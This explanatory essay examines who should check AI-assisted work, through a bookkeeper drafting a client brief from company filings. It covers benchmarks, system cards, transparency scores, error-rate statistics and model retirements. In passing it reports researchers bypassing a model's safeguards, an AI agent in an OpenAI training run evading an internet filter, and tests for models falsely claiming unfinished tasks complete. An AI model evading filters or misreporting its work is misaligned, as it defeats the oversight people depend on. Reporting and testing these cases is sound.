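# Who should check AI-assisted work when users cannot assess the model before they use it

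## Users, firms and providers, and the two kinds of checking

People use AI tools to draft letters, summarise contracts and pull figures out of company accounts. The tools make mistakes, and a wrong number looks the same as a right one. Somebody has to catch the mistakes before a client, a court or a customer acts on them, but it is not obvious who, because the person closest to the output usually knows least about the tool. A small firm cannot run its own large-scale tests, inspect how a developer trains its models or find out what the developer will do with them next year. The usual advice to check whatever the tool produces is good, but it deals with only part of the problem.

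### The three parties

A provider is a company that develops an AI model or tool and offers it to others, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. A deployer, a term from the European Union's AI Act, is a firm, public body or professional that uses such a tool in its work. An ordinary user is a person who uses the tool without the expertise, access or time to test it. One person can hold two of these roles. For example, a self-employed bookkeeper is both a deployer and an ordinary user.

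The provider knows most about the model because it chose the training data and ran the tests, and only the provider can change the model for everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes this knowledge as largely proprietary and notes that commercial considerations make sharing it difficult. The provider's knowledge is also limited, because tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use.

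The deployer knows what the work is for and who will rely on it. It decides which tools staff may use, on what kind of account, and whether a second person reads the result. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took public comments on how to hold developers and deployers to account. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) finds good reasons to hold both responsible, developers because they have privileged knowledge and deployers because the context of use shapes the effects. It adds that a deployer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purposes) becomes a developer as well.

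The ordinary user has one advantage over both. She has this particular draft in front of her, and often the documents behind it.

### A one-page brief for a client

A bookkeeper at a twelve-person firm, for example, has a client who sells on credit to three listed companies. The client wants one page on how the companies are doing, with last year's revenue, operating margin and debt for each. The bookkeeper gives a general chatbot the three annual filings and the client's list of unpaid invoices, so that the draft can mention how much the client is owed. The chatbot produces a tidy page within minutes.

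*Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on filings with the US securities regulator, sorts the errors that models make, which include using the wrong fiscal year, the wrong units or currency, the wrong company, or the right inputs in the wrong formula. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes chatbots that mix figures from different periods, currencies or even firms as if they were comparable. Suppose that one of the three companies on that page reports in euros and closes its books in June. The draft might list its revenue in the same column as the other two companies' dollar figures, and a reader without the filings would have no reason to suspect an error.

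Each party can do something about this, though at different moments:

| Step | The bookkeeper | The firm | The provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Can try questions whose answers she already knows | Can compare published test results and read the contract | Can measure error rates on financial tasks and publish them |
| Pasting in filings and invoices | Can leave the client's data out | Can set rules on what staff may paste, and pay for a business account | Decides how long to keep chats and whether to train on them |
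| Drafting | Can ask for the page number behind each figure | Can insist on a tool that displays its sources | Can add a calculator, source links or warnings |
| Reading the draft | Can compare every figure with the filing | Can have a colleague repeat the comparison | Does not know what the client needs the page for |
| Sending the brief | Decides whether it is ready | Can require a sign-off and keep a log of errors | Hears of a mistake only if somebody reports it |

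An error that is still in the work when the user sends it is an escaped error. Large firms also send out work with such errors. AB, the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, counts four major scandals within a year over reports from the Big Four accounting firms. Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a government report with invented citations. In May 2026, EY Canada recalled a report in which hallucinations (material the AI had made up) affected up to 60 percent of the references.

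### Judging the tool and checking the page

Pre-use assessment means judging a tool and its provider before relying on them, as the bookkeeper does when she picks a chatbot. Output checking means examining a particular piece of AI-assisted work before using it, as she does when she checks the brief against the filings.

The open filings matter because reading a page closely is not enough to check it. In How to Speak Data's *Hallucinations in AI Analytics*, a practitioner who teaches data analysis describes asking ChatGPT for a line chart of monthly sales. ChatGPT sorted the months alphabetically and then numbered them 1 to 12 along the axis, which hid the mistake. The practitioner noticed only because the data were fake and the sales should have risen. Someone who knew nothing about the data could have studied the chart closely without finding the error.

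Suppose the bookkeeper compares all nine figures with the filings and finds them correct. She still doesn't know what happened to the invoice list. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large US providers as of May 2025. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Uploaded files could be part of the training material, and some of the providers kept chats indefinitely. This information was hard to find, since OpenAI alone spread its terms over at least six documents.

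The type of account also affects how a provider handles users' data. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that OpenAI used chats from free and Plus accounts for training unless the user opted out, but protected enterprise data by default. It also cites a US court order of May 2025 that required OpenAI to preserve chats users had deleted. Providers often revise such terms, so these details may be out of date. Under any terms, the bookkeeper may be unable to tell from a brief which type of account was used, because briefs from personal and enterprise accounts can match word for word.

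Choosing a provider carefully leaves the opposite gap. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. Anthropic came first in the July 2026 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), though its overall grade was only a C+, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. A firm that chose its chatbot by this index would choose Anthropic's Claude.

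It would still get wrong figures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59 percent in October 2026 on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a benchmark of difficult questions about public company filings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40 percent, and a model from Meta, which ranks fourth in the safety index, also finished ahead of Claude. OpenAI, which shares a C with Google DeepMind in the index, scored 53.54 percent with GPT-6 Astra. The rankings for safety practice and accuracy on filings do not match, and there was little reason to expect them to.

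Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's own tool, Claude, had introduced a faulty citation into an expert report that the company filed in a copyright case. The link, volume, page numbers and year were correct, which may help explain why a manual review missed the errors. An associate at the company's law firm took the blame.

### Three things to ask beforehand

**How often does the tool err on this task?** The error rate depends heavily on the task. On the Vals AI benchmark, the best score on general quantitative questions, such as extracting reported figures and working out growth rates, was 81.8 percent. The best score was 52.0 percent on comparables, where the model has to put several companies on the same footing, and 34.5 percent on financial modelling. The bookkeeper's brief becomes more like these harder tasks when she asks which of the three companies carries the most debt for its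 size, even though it looks like simple extraction. *FinVerBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study with an even wider spread, from 95.6 percent on simple look-ups to near zero on calculations with several variables. Those models are old by now, and the difference between tasks is more informative than the scores themselves.

None of these percentages is the share of wrong numbers she should expect. Vals AI writes its questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst, and most of her questions are easier. It also gives no credit when an answer misses an essential fact, and it uses three language models to grade the answers.

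Trying the tool once or twice does not settle the matter either, because one good brief is weak evidence that the next will be good. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested models on spreadsheet and document work, with five attempts at each task. The best model got only 54 percent of the tasks right all five times (*Introducing AA-AnalystAgent*). Even a tool with a 90 percent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt has only a 59 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row. The firm wants to estimate its model risk, the chance of loss because an output is wrong or because somebody uses it for a purpose it does not suit.

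Provider governance covers how a company makes, supervises and discloses its decisions on safety, data and release. In the Future of Life Institute's index, nine companies received grades for governance and accountability ranging from one B to four Fs. The institute is mainly concerned with large-scale dangers from AI, so these grades are only loosely relevant to work on an invoice list. They can also become outdated. Axios reported that the index's reviewers found that four companies, including Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

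**Continuity** means that the tool stays available and behaves the same. A bookkeeper who has used one model for a year has some sense of where it makes mistakes, but replacing the model can make that knowledge worthless. Newer versions are not always better at a given job. In Vals AI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 53.76 percent and GPT-6 Sol scores 49.05 percent. That gap on one benchmark may not mean much, but it gives no reason to assume the newer version is better. Published test results also go out of date. Vals AI has already replaced this version of the benchmark and does not run it on new models.

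Output checking can help the firm estimate error rates. If it logs every mistake its staff find, it will have its own estimate for its kind of work after a few dozen briefs. Checking briefs will not help it assess governance or continuity, however many it checks.

### Automation bias and human oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong suggestion. If the chatbot leaves out that one of the three companies has restated its revenue, and the bookkeeper never looks, she makes an omission error. If she has the right debt figure in her own notes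 and replaces it with the chatbot's wrong one, she makes a commission error.

Over-trust is the belief that a tool errs less often than it does. A person can hold an accurate belief about the error rate and still skip the check. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when they liked AI, and also when the correction took more effort. Telling users that chatbots make mistakes addresses over-trust but does not reduce the effort of correcting those mistakes.

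The standard remedy is human oversight, in which people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that this is deliberate work that somebody has to assign. They distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs; systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs; and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. The same person can use a system and oversee it, as the bookkeeper does when she corrects her own brief. The firm's owner would be doing systemic oversight by reviewing the error log every quarter.

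Effective oversight requires more than putting a person in place. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which watches over data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats a decision as automated in effect if a person accepts the output mainly because a system produced it. Gaube and colleagues say an overseer needs the relevant information, the ability to notice and interpret it, the authority to intervene and a workable way of doing so. They warn that people without these are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A bookkeeper who signs off on a chatbot's work, for example, is overseeing it only if she has the filings, enough time to check them and permission to miss the deadline.

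Gaube and colleagues wrote their framework for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, and a client brief hardly needs all of it. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) advises making oversight proportionate to the risk.

### Four answers to the question of responsibility

The simplest answer is that whoever uses the output is responsible for it. The bookkeeper had the filings and decided to send the brief, so she is responsible for its contents, just as she would be if a junior colleague had drafted it.

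Others would hold the firm responsible because it chose the tool, set the deadline and took the client's fee. It can also order a second check or a better account when an employee cannot.

One argument for making the provider responsible for checking is that it knows things from testing the model that no one else knows, and only it can fix a fault for all users at once. It also earns money from every user.

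Another approach divides responsibility according to each party's ability to prevent the harm. The bookkeeper would then answer for a figure she could have compared with the filing, the firm for letting client invoices into a personal account, and the provider for a known defect it did not disclose. Many commenters to NTIA wanted something similar, with responsibility based on each party's role throughout a system's life.

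## What a user can learn about a model and its provider before use

How much responsibility the bookkeeper should bear depends partly on what she could have found out beforehand. Suppose she spends an afternoon choosing a chatbot for client briefs. She wants to know how often it gets a figure from a filing wrong, what happens to the invoice list, whether the provider is careful, and whether the chatbot will work the same way next spring. Most large providers publish something on these subjects, some of it at great length.

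| Her question | Where she can look | What she can find there |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it get a figure wrong? | System card, benchmark tables | Scores on other people's tasks |
| What happens to the invoices? | Privacy policy, terms for her type of account, settings page | Whether the provider trains on chats and how long it keeps them, if she finds the right document |
| Is the company careful? | Safety framework, system card | Its rules and test results for extreme dangers such as weapons |
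| Will the tool stay the same? | Change log, versioning policy | Past changes and, at some companies, the procedure for retiring a model |

### The documents and their length

The longest of these is usually the system card, a report in which a provider describes a new model and the tests it ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has at least 210 pages, since the last entry in its table of contents starts on page 210. The card for the preceding models has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards in his newsletter, had 244 pages to read for his review *Claude Opus 4.8* only six weeks after the previous model came out.

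At two minutes a page, the Fable 5.1 card would take the bookkeeper seven hours to read. She would more likely use the table of contents to find the parts that concern her. The results on made-up facts start on page 122 and fill about a page, and the tests on professional work start on page 191 and fill about five. The assessment of whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends takes up nearly 50 pages, and an assessment of the model's own welfare takes up more than 25. The card therefore has little for someone who wants three companies' revenue on one page, though its balance may suit safety researchers and regulators.

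Even the relevant results need interpretation. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, some on Mythos 5.1, which only vetted people and organisations can use directly, and others on Fable 5.1, which is on general sale. The two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. On factual questions that it had to answer without looking anything up, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score hardly changed. A bookkeeper would probably prefer a blank to a wrong number, so the new model may be worse for her than the net score suggests.

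Anthropic (2026) also publishes shorter, plain-language summaries of its system cards on its Transparency Hub. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the company asked factual questions on 41 subjects, again without letting the model look anything up. It also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task that was not done. These tests are closer to her concerns than most of the card. However, she will be giving the chatbot the filings, so its memory for facts is not the main issue. Anthropic notes that the scores for misleading behaviour are most useful for comparing models, because it scores sessions for each behaviour even when that behaviour is unlikely to come up.

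A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers catastrophic risks. Under it, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also raised, from very low to low, its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from unintended model behaviour. Anthropic published these unwelcome findings, which is a weak sign of good governance, but the bookkeeper can't use them to judge whether the model confuses euros with dollars.

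The invoice list should be easier, because the provider knows what it does with uploaded files. But Anthropic's descriptions of its training data vary. The Fable 5.1 card does not mention users' data in its list of training material. The Transparency Hub lists "user data" for Claude Opus 5.5, without qualification. For Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the hub limits this to data from feedback or bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted for training. Anthropic released all four models within about five weeks. The practice may well be the same for all four, with only the wording different, but she can't tell from these descriptions. She would have to read the privacy policy and the terms for her account. At OpenAI, King and colleagues found this information scattered over several documents.

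A long system card can still be incomplete. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's brief overview of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro. He much preferred Anthropic's, but complained that both companies described tests without giving the results.

### What the Transparency Index measures

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured disclosure across the industry. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company publishes a change log for its main model. IBM scored 95. Elon Musk's company xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. (The unrounded figure for 2025 is 40.69, and the project page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives 41.)

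Part of the drop reflects changes in how the companies were assessed rather than greater secrecy on their part. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and the team set a higher bar for several of them. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, and the team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13. Participation can affect scores because a company that writes its own report can publish facts that nobody outside could have found. Such new facts explained much of the rise in scores in 2024.

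Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it stopped in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, reports that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and how the models affect society. The bookkeeper does not need most of this information, such as how many chips a company used. Training data matters to her because her client's invoices could end up in it, and because it may already have contained the questions that the company later used to test the model. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and test questions.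 Companies usually published test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

A company's total score can also mislead a bookkeeper about the things she cares about. Anthropic disclosed enough to score on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI did, and on others besides, so its total was higher. One of the two it missed was the policy for keeping and deleting users' data. A bookkeeper who chose Anthropic for its higher total would have picked the company that disclosed less about how long it keeps her client's invoices.

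None of the 100 indicators covers the error rate on a particular kind of office work. Even if a provider scored 100, a user would still not know how many of her briefs would contain a wrong figure.

### Why a public score is not her error rate

A user can read a benchmark table in a minute, but her own error rate also depends on her mix of tasks. For a user who asks about company filings, the tests that Vals AI runs on such filings come closest to her work, though they are harder than most of what she asks. Suppose one model matched the best Vals AI scores on questions about reported figures (81.8 percent) and on comparisons between companies (52.0 percent). She would get 79 percent of answers right if one question in ten asked for a comparison and the rest asked about reported figures, but 67 percent if half asked for a comparison.

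A benchmark can itself be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests, and AI companies long used it to advertise their models. OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up 16 percent of the full set. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

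Flawed tests make a model look worse than it is, and problems it has already seen make it look better, so a reader can't correct a score by a fixed amount. OpenAI audited a second coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in the same year. Anyone who looks up an old score on either benchmark should also check the audit.

SWE-bench Verified tests coding, which the bookkeeper doesn't need, but it was among the most closely watched benchmarks in the field, and there is little reason to think that less prominent ones are more reliable. Tests on company filings have a particular weakness because annual reports are public, so a model may have read the old ones during training. It could then do well on the test partly from memory, and do worse on a report that came out last week.

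Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that passes it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September 2026, reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all providers, and 99.9 percent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions.

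Both figures are valid. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the other harness better shows what Astra can do with its maker's software. But the bookkeeper's chat app is also a harness, and it determines how much of a 150-page filing the model can read at once and whether the model can use a calculator. She is unlikely to know how it differs from the harness behind the score she looked up, and the 37-point gap on one benchmark suggests that such differences can have a large effect.

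### Testing the tool herself

She could instead give the chatbot real work and check every draft against the filings. If she finds no errors, what can she conclude?

Say that the tool gets a share q of drafts wrong, and that one draft's errors do not make errors in another more likely. The chance of k clean drafts in a row is then (1 − q)^k. She can rule out any error rate that would make such a run very unlikely, conventionally less than 5 percent. Setting (1 − q)^k equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives an upper bound of

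q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

For k above about 20 this is close to 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The bound is standard statistics and goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint on measuring the time that AI saves, applies it to AI drafts. If the bookkeeper writes one brief a week, her testing would go like this:

| Clean drafts in a row | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) | Time at one brief a week |
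|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5 weeks |
| 10 | 26% | 10 weeks |
| 20 | 14% | 5 months |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 year |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2 years |
| 352 | 0.85% | nearly 7 years |

The second row means that a tool that got 26 percent of drafts wrong would still produce ten drafts in a row without errors about one time in twenty. The last row comes from an example in which Lijo calculates that a user should keep checking unless the error rate is below about 0.85 percent. Checking 352 drafts at half an hour each would take 176 hours, more than four full working weeks.

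A good but imperfect tool will usually need an even larger test. A chatbot that gets one draft in 200 wrong has an error rate of 0.5 percent, well below 0.85 percent, but it has only a 17 percent chance of getting through 352 drafts without an error. Most bookkeepers who tested it would therefore see at least one error, and supporting the same claim with one error takes about 560 drafts in total.

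Counting figures instead of briefs would not save her time. Each brief has nine figures, so 40 briefs would give her 360, and if all were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.83 percent per figure. But the client receives whole briefs, and at that rate about 7.2 percent of them would contain an error, which is the same bound she gets from 40 clean drafts.

The calculation also assumes that the drafts she tests are like the ones she will rely on. Forty briefs on the same three companies are weak evidence about a fourth company that reports in yen. It also assumes that the model stays the same. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and its successor ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A bookkeeper who began testing on the first day would have had about ten drafts by then. If none contained errors, she could have ruled out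 error rates above 26 percent, but for a model that was no longer the latest. Her results would still be some evidence about the new model, since successive models have a lot in common, but the 26 percent bound would not apply to it. She could continue using the old model only as long as Anthropic kept it available.

A short trial is much better at exposing a bad tool than at confirming a good one. If a chatbot gets 30 percent of drafts wrong, a sample of ten will include at least one faulty draft 97 percent of the time. If it gets 1 percent wrong, the sample will include one only about 10 percent of the time. A short trial can therefore give a user reason to avoid a tool, but not enough evidence to stop checking its work.

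### Earlier research on disclosure

Buyers in other markets have long had the same problem. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) built on an existing distinction between qualities a buyer can judge before purchase and those that become clear in use. It added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even afterwards. For example, a car owner can tell that the car runs again after a repair, but not whether it needed the new part.

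A chatbot has all of these kinds of quality. The bookkeeper can compare prices before she subscribes, and she will learn within a week whether she likes how it writes. To find out whether a figure is right, she has to open the filing, which takes effort each time. What the provider does with the invoices is fully a credence quality, because she cannot learn it by using the chatbot, however long she uses it.

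The comparison with car repair is limited because Darby and Karni were mainly interested in sellers who know the truth and profit from hiding it. A provider knows what it does with uploaded files, but it probably doesn't know the error rate on this bookkeeper's briefs either, because it has never seen her mix of clients and questions. Forcing the provider to disclose more would help her learn how it handles her files, but would help much less with the error rate.

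More disclosure also takes more time to read. McDonald and Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American internet user would need about 244 hours a year to read, word for word, the privacy policy of every site they visited. The bookkeeper uses only a handful of AI tools, so her burden is far smaller. She could read one provider's privacy terms in an evening, but she would have to reread them whenever they changed, and her other software and suppliers have their own terms.

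The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider went further in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), arguing that laws requiring companies to inform their customers mostly fail. A single disclosure may be too long and complex to use, and even short ones become so numerous that people ignore them all. System cards have both problems, since each runs to hundreds of pages and a new one appears every few weeks. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubted that simpler language would help, because a complicated subject remains complicated. The Transparency Hub partly supports this view. Its sentences are easy to follow, but a reader still has to know what a score on simulated sessions implies for her own work.

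Their criticism is strongest if disclosures are meant for customers to read, but disclosures can also help people who never open them. Wan and colleagues expect their index to make companies more open partly by supporting others who can push for change, such as policymakers, journalists, investors and consumers. Mowshowitz has read so many system cards that in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he concentrates on what is new. A bookkeeper can follow a reviewer like him with much less effort than reading the card would take. But expert readers pursue their own interests, and much of his contents list covers biological threats, autonomy and cyberattacks.

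### What she can still decide

The afternoon is still worthwhile, because she can make a few useful choices without knowing the exact error rate, and some of them do not depend on the error rate at all.

A user can avoid vendors she knows nothing about. In perhaps twenty minutes, she can check whether a company names the model behind its tool, publishes a policy for keeping and deleting data, and records changes to the product. A vendor that does none of this has given her too little reason to trust it. This check is crude, since well-known companies can be secretive too. OpenAI and Google were among six companies that scored zero in the index's section on basic information about the model. The check will still rule out some of the worst vendors, and a trial of ten questions with known answers will probably rule out any others whose tools make errors often.

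The best solution is to keep the invoices out of the chatbot. The client wants to know how much each of the three companies owes, so the bookkeeper can add up the invoices in a spreadsheet and type the three totals into the finished brief. This takes a few minutes, and the provider's retention policy won't matter for the invoices. If the bookkeeper has to upload client data, she can use a business account, turn off training on her chats where the provider allows it, and avoid sending feedback on those conversations, because Anthropic's summaries list feedback as a possible source of training data.

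She can also decide which tasks to give the tool, and she knows more about those tasks than the provider does. After ten drafts without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 26 percent. If an error takes 20 minutes to fix, she loses at most about five minutes per draft on average, which she may reasonably accept. If an error takes ten hours to fix because the client has acted on a wrong debt figure, the average loss could be more than two and a half hours per draft. Ten clean drafts are far too few to rely on for a task like that, so she should do it by hand or check every figure.

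This works only if she recognises the high-stakes tasks. A request for each company's debt looks routine, and she may not know that the client plans to use the answer to decide whether to keep selling to those companies on credit. She can ask the client what the page is for before she opens the chatbot.

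## What happens when a provider changes, suspends or withdraws a tool

The bookkeeper may choose her chatbot with care, keep the invoices out of it and check every figure, yet find one morning that the model she relies on is missing from the menu or now rounds revenue to the nearest billion. She has done nothing wrong, but she still has to finish the brief by Friday.

Five kinds of event can interrupt her work. They differ mostly in how much warning she gets and how long the gap lasts.

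| Event | Usual notice | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Short outage | None | A few hours of work, which matters mainly near a deadline |
| Change in the model's behaviour | A line in a change log, often on the same day | Prompts she has refined, and her sense of where the tool errs |
| Retirement of a version | About two weeks to six months | Saved settings and scripts that name the old version |
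| Suspension for safety or legal reasons | Hours or none | Everything that depends on that model, for an unknown time |
| Commercial dispute or insolvency | Weeks or months in a dispute, possibly none in an insolvency | Access through that product, and perhaps the chats stored in it |

She can assume there will be outages, though she can't predict a particular one. If she has the filings on her own computer, she can wait or do the page by hand.

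### Changes under the same name

A change in behaviour is harder to notice because the tool keeps working. In February 2026 OpenAI changed the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant, both in ChatGPT and for outside developers, without changing the model's name. It said answers would be more measured and would more reliably put the most important information first. Most users may have liked the change, but a prompt written for the old style could now produce different output. The Decoder reported that a later update to GPT-5.5 also removed Canvas, a side panel for editing text.

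A user's own settings can also cause the model to change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that users who had selected "Latest" moved to a newer model automatically, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it. ChatGPT may also switch to another model after a user reaches a usage limit, so two briefs written on the same afternoon could come from different models.

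A diligent user could expect the tool to change but could hardly predict how. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* has 14 dated entries between August 10 and September 10, 2026, covering sticker packs and restaurant reservations as well as new models. Reading them all would be a poor use of her time. She would do better to choose a model by name and retest it when the drafts start to look different.

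### The retirement of GPT-5.5

OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex on October 14, 2026. Access through the API, the interface other software uses to call a model, did not change, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that Codex users who signed in with a subscription would lose the model, while those who used an API key could keep it.

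The Russian report Jin (2026), *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию*, gave the retirement date on September 17, so users had at least 27 days. Someone who only chats just needs to pick another model and check whether her prompts still do what she wants. Old conversations may also continue differently. When OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT, it warned that older chats now ran on a newer model and might produce different outputs.

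Users could easily have foreseen this retirement, though not its exact date. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1 had left ChatGPT in March, and 9to5Mac reported that GPT-5.4 would be removed in July after GPT-5.6 arrived. Anyone who had followed these changes could assume that GPT-5.5 had only months left.

The length of notice is less predictable. OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice when it announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It had already withdrawn that model once and brought it back after some paying users asked for more time. According to The Decoder, the notice period is 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

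API customers have firmer terms. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets these minimum periods:

- six months for generally available models
- three months for specialised variants
- as little as two weeks for previews

Providers can shorten any of these notice periods if safety or compliance requires it. There may also be no replacement. OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would shut down its Sora 2 video models and named no substitute.

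How much notice ChatGPT users get also depends on their plan. CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5* reports that when GPT-5.5 Instant became the default, paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, but free users could not. OpenAI also lets large organisations and universities switch on some older models for a limited time, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Giving API customers longer notice is fair because they may have to rewrite software, while a chat user only opens a menu. But 15 days is harder to justify for a bookkeeper who has spent a year building habits around one model.

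### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would disable Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, for all customers. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access as well.

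Willison (2026) ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:59 pm Eastern time, less than five hours after the order, and then got an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Claude model.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which gives the company's side of a dispute with the government, argues that the finding was minor because several less capable models could identify the same flaws. It adds that the original letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

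The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after 18 full days without the model. McCann (2026) counts 19 days in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, while the headline of Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, uses a rounded-down figure.

The disruption depended on how people used the model. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report, summarises Anthropic's notice to developers. New sessions opened in the user's default model or Opus 4.8, existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and software that called Fable 5 stopped getting answers. A bookkeeper using the chat app would have lost a conversation and continued with an older model, while a firm with its own software would have had errors until somebody changed the model's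 name in the code.

Fable 5 also came back slightly changed. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and admitted that it would flag more harmless coding work. The company also planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it through usage credits. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed this change until July 12 after complaints.

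A diligent user could have expected some trouble, because Anthropic had said at the launch that people would probably find ways around some of the safeguards. But a user could not reasonably have predicted a worldwide shutdown on the fourth day, and Anthropic itself had only hours to react. The most a user could reasonably have done was to avoid relying on a newly released model to meet a deadline. The older Claude models kept working throughout.

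It is less clear from OpenAI's wording whether its pause in September affected customers. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that an AI agent in a training run had bypassed an internet filter on September 20. OpenAI said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and also "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a trained model, and tools can include web search or a program that opens files. If the pause applied to customers, it could have removed the features that a chatbot needs to read a filing. The Associated Press described it as a pause in training.

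Axios had reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training in August, so another pause was plausible. No outsider could have known when it would happen, because the timing depended on an incident inside the company.

### Cursor and the risk of a middleman

Cursor is a code editor that offers its users models from other companies. SpaceX bought it in August 2026, and on August 28 OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of November 12 and said that Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that Cursor could choose an earlier date, so its users could not count on the full notice period.

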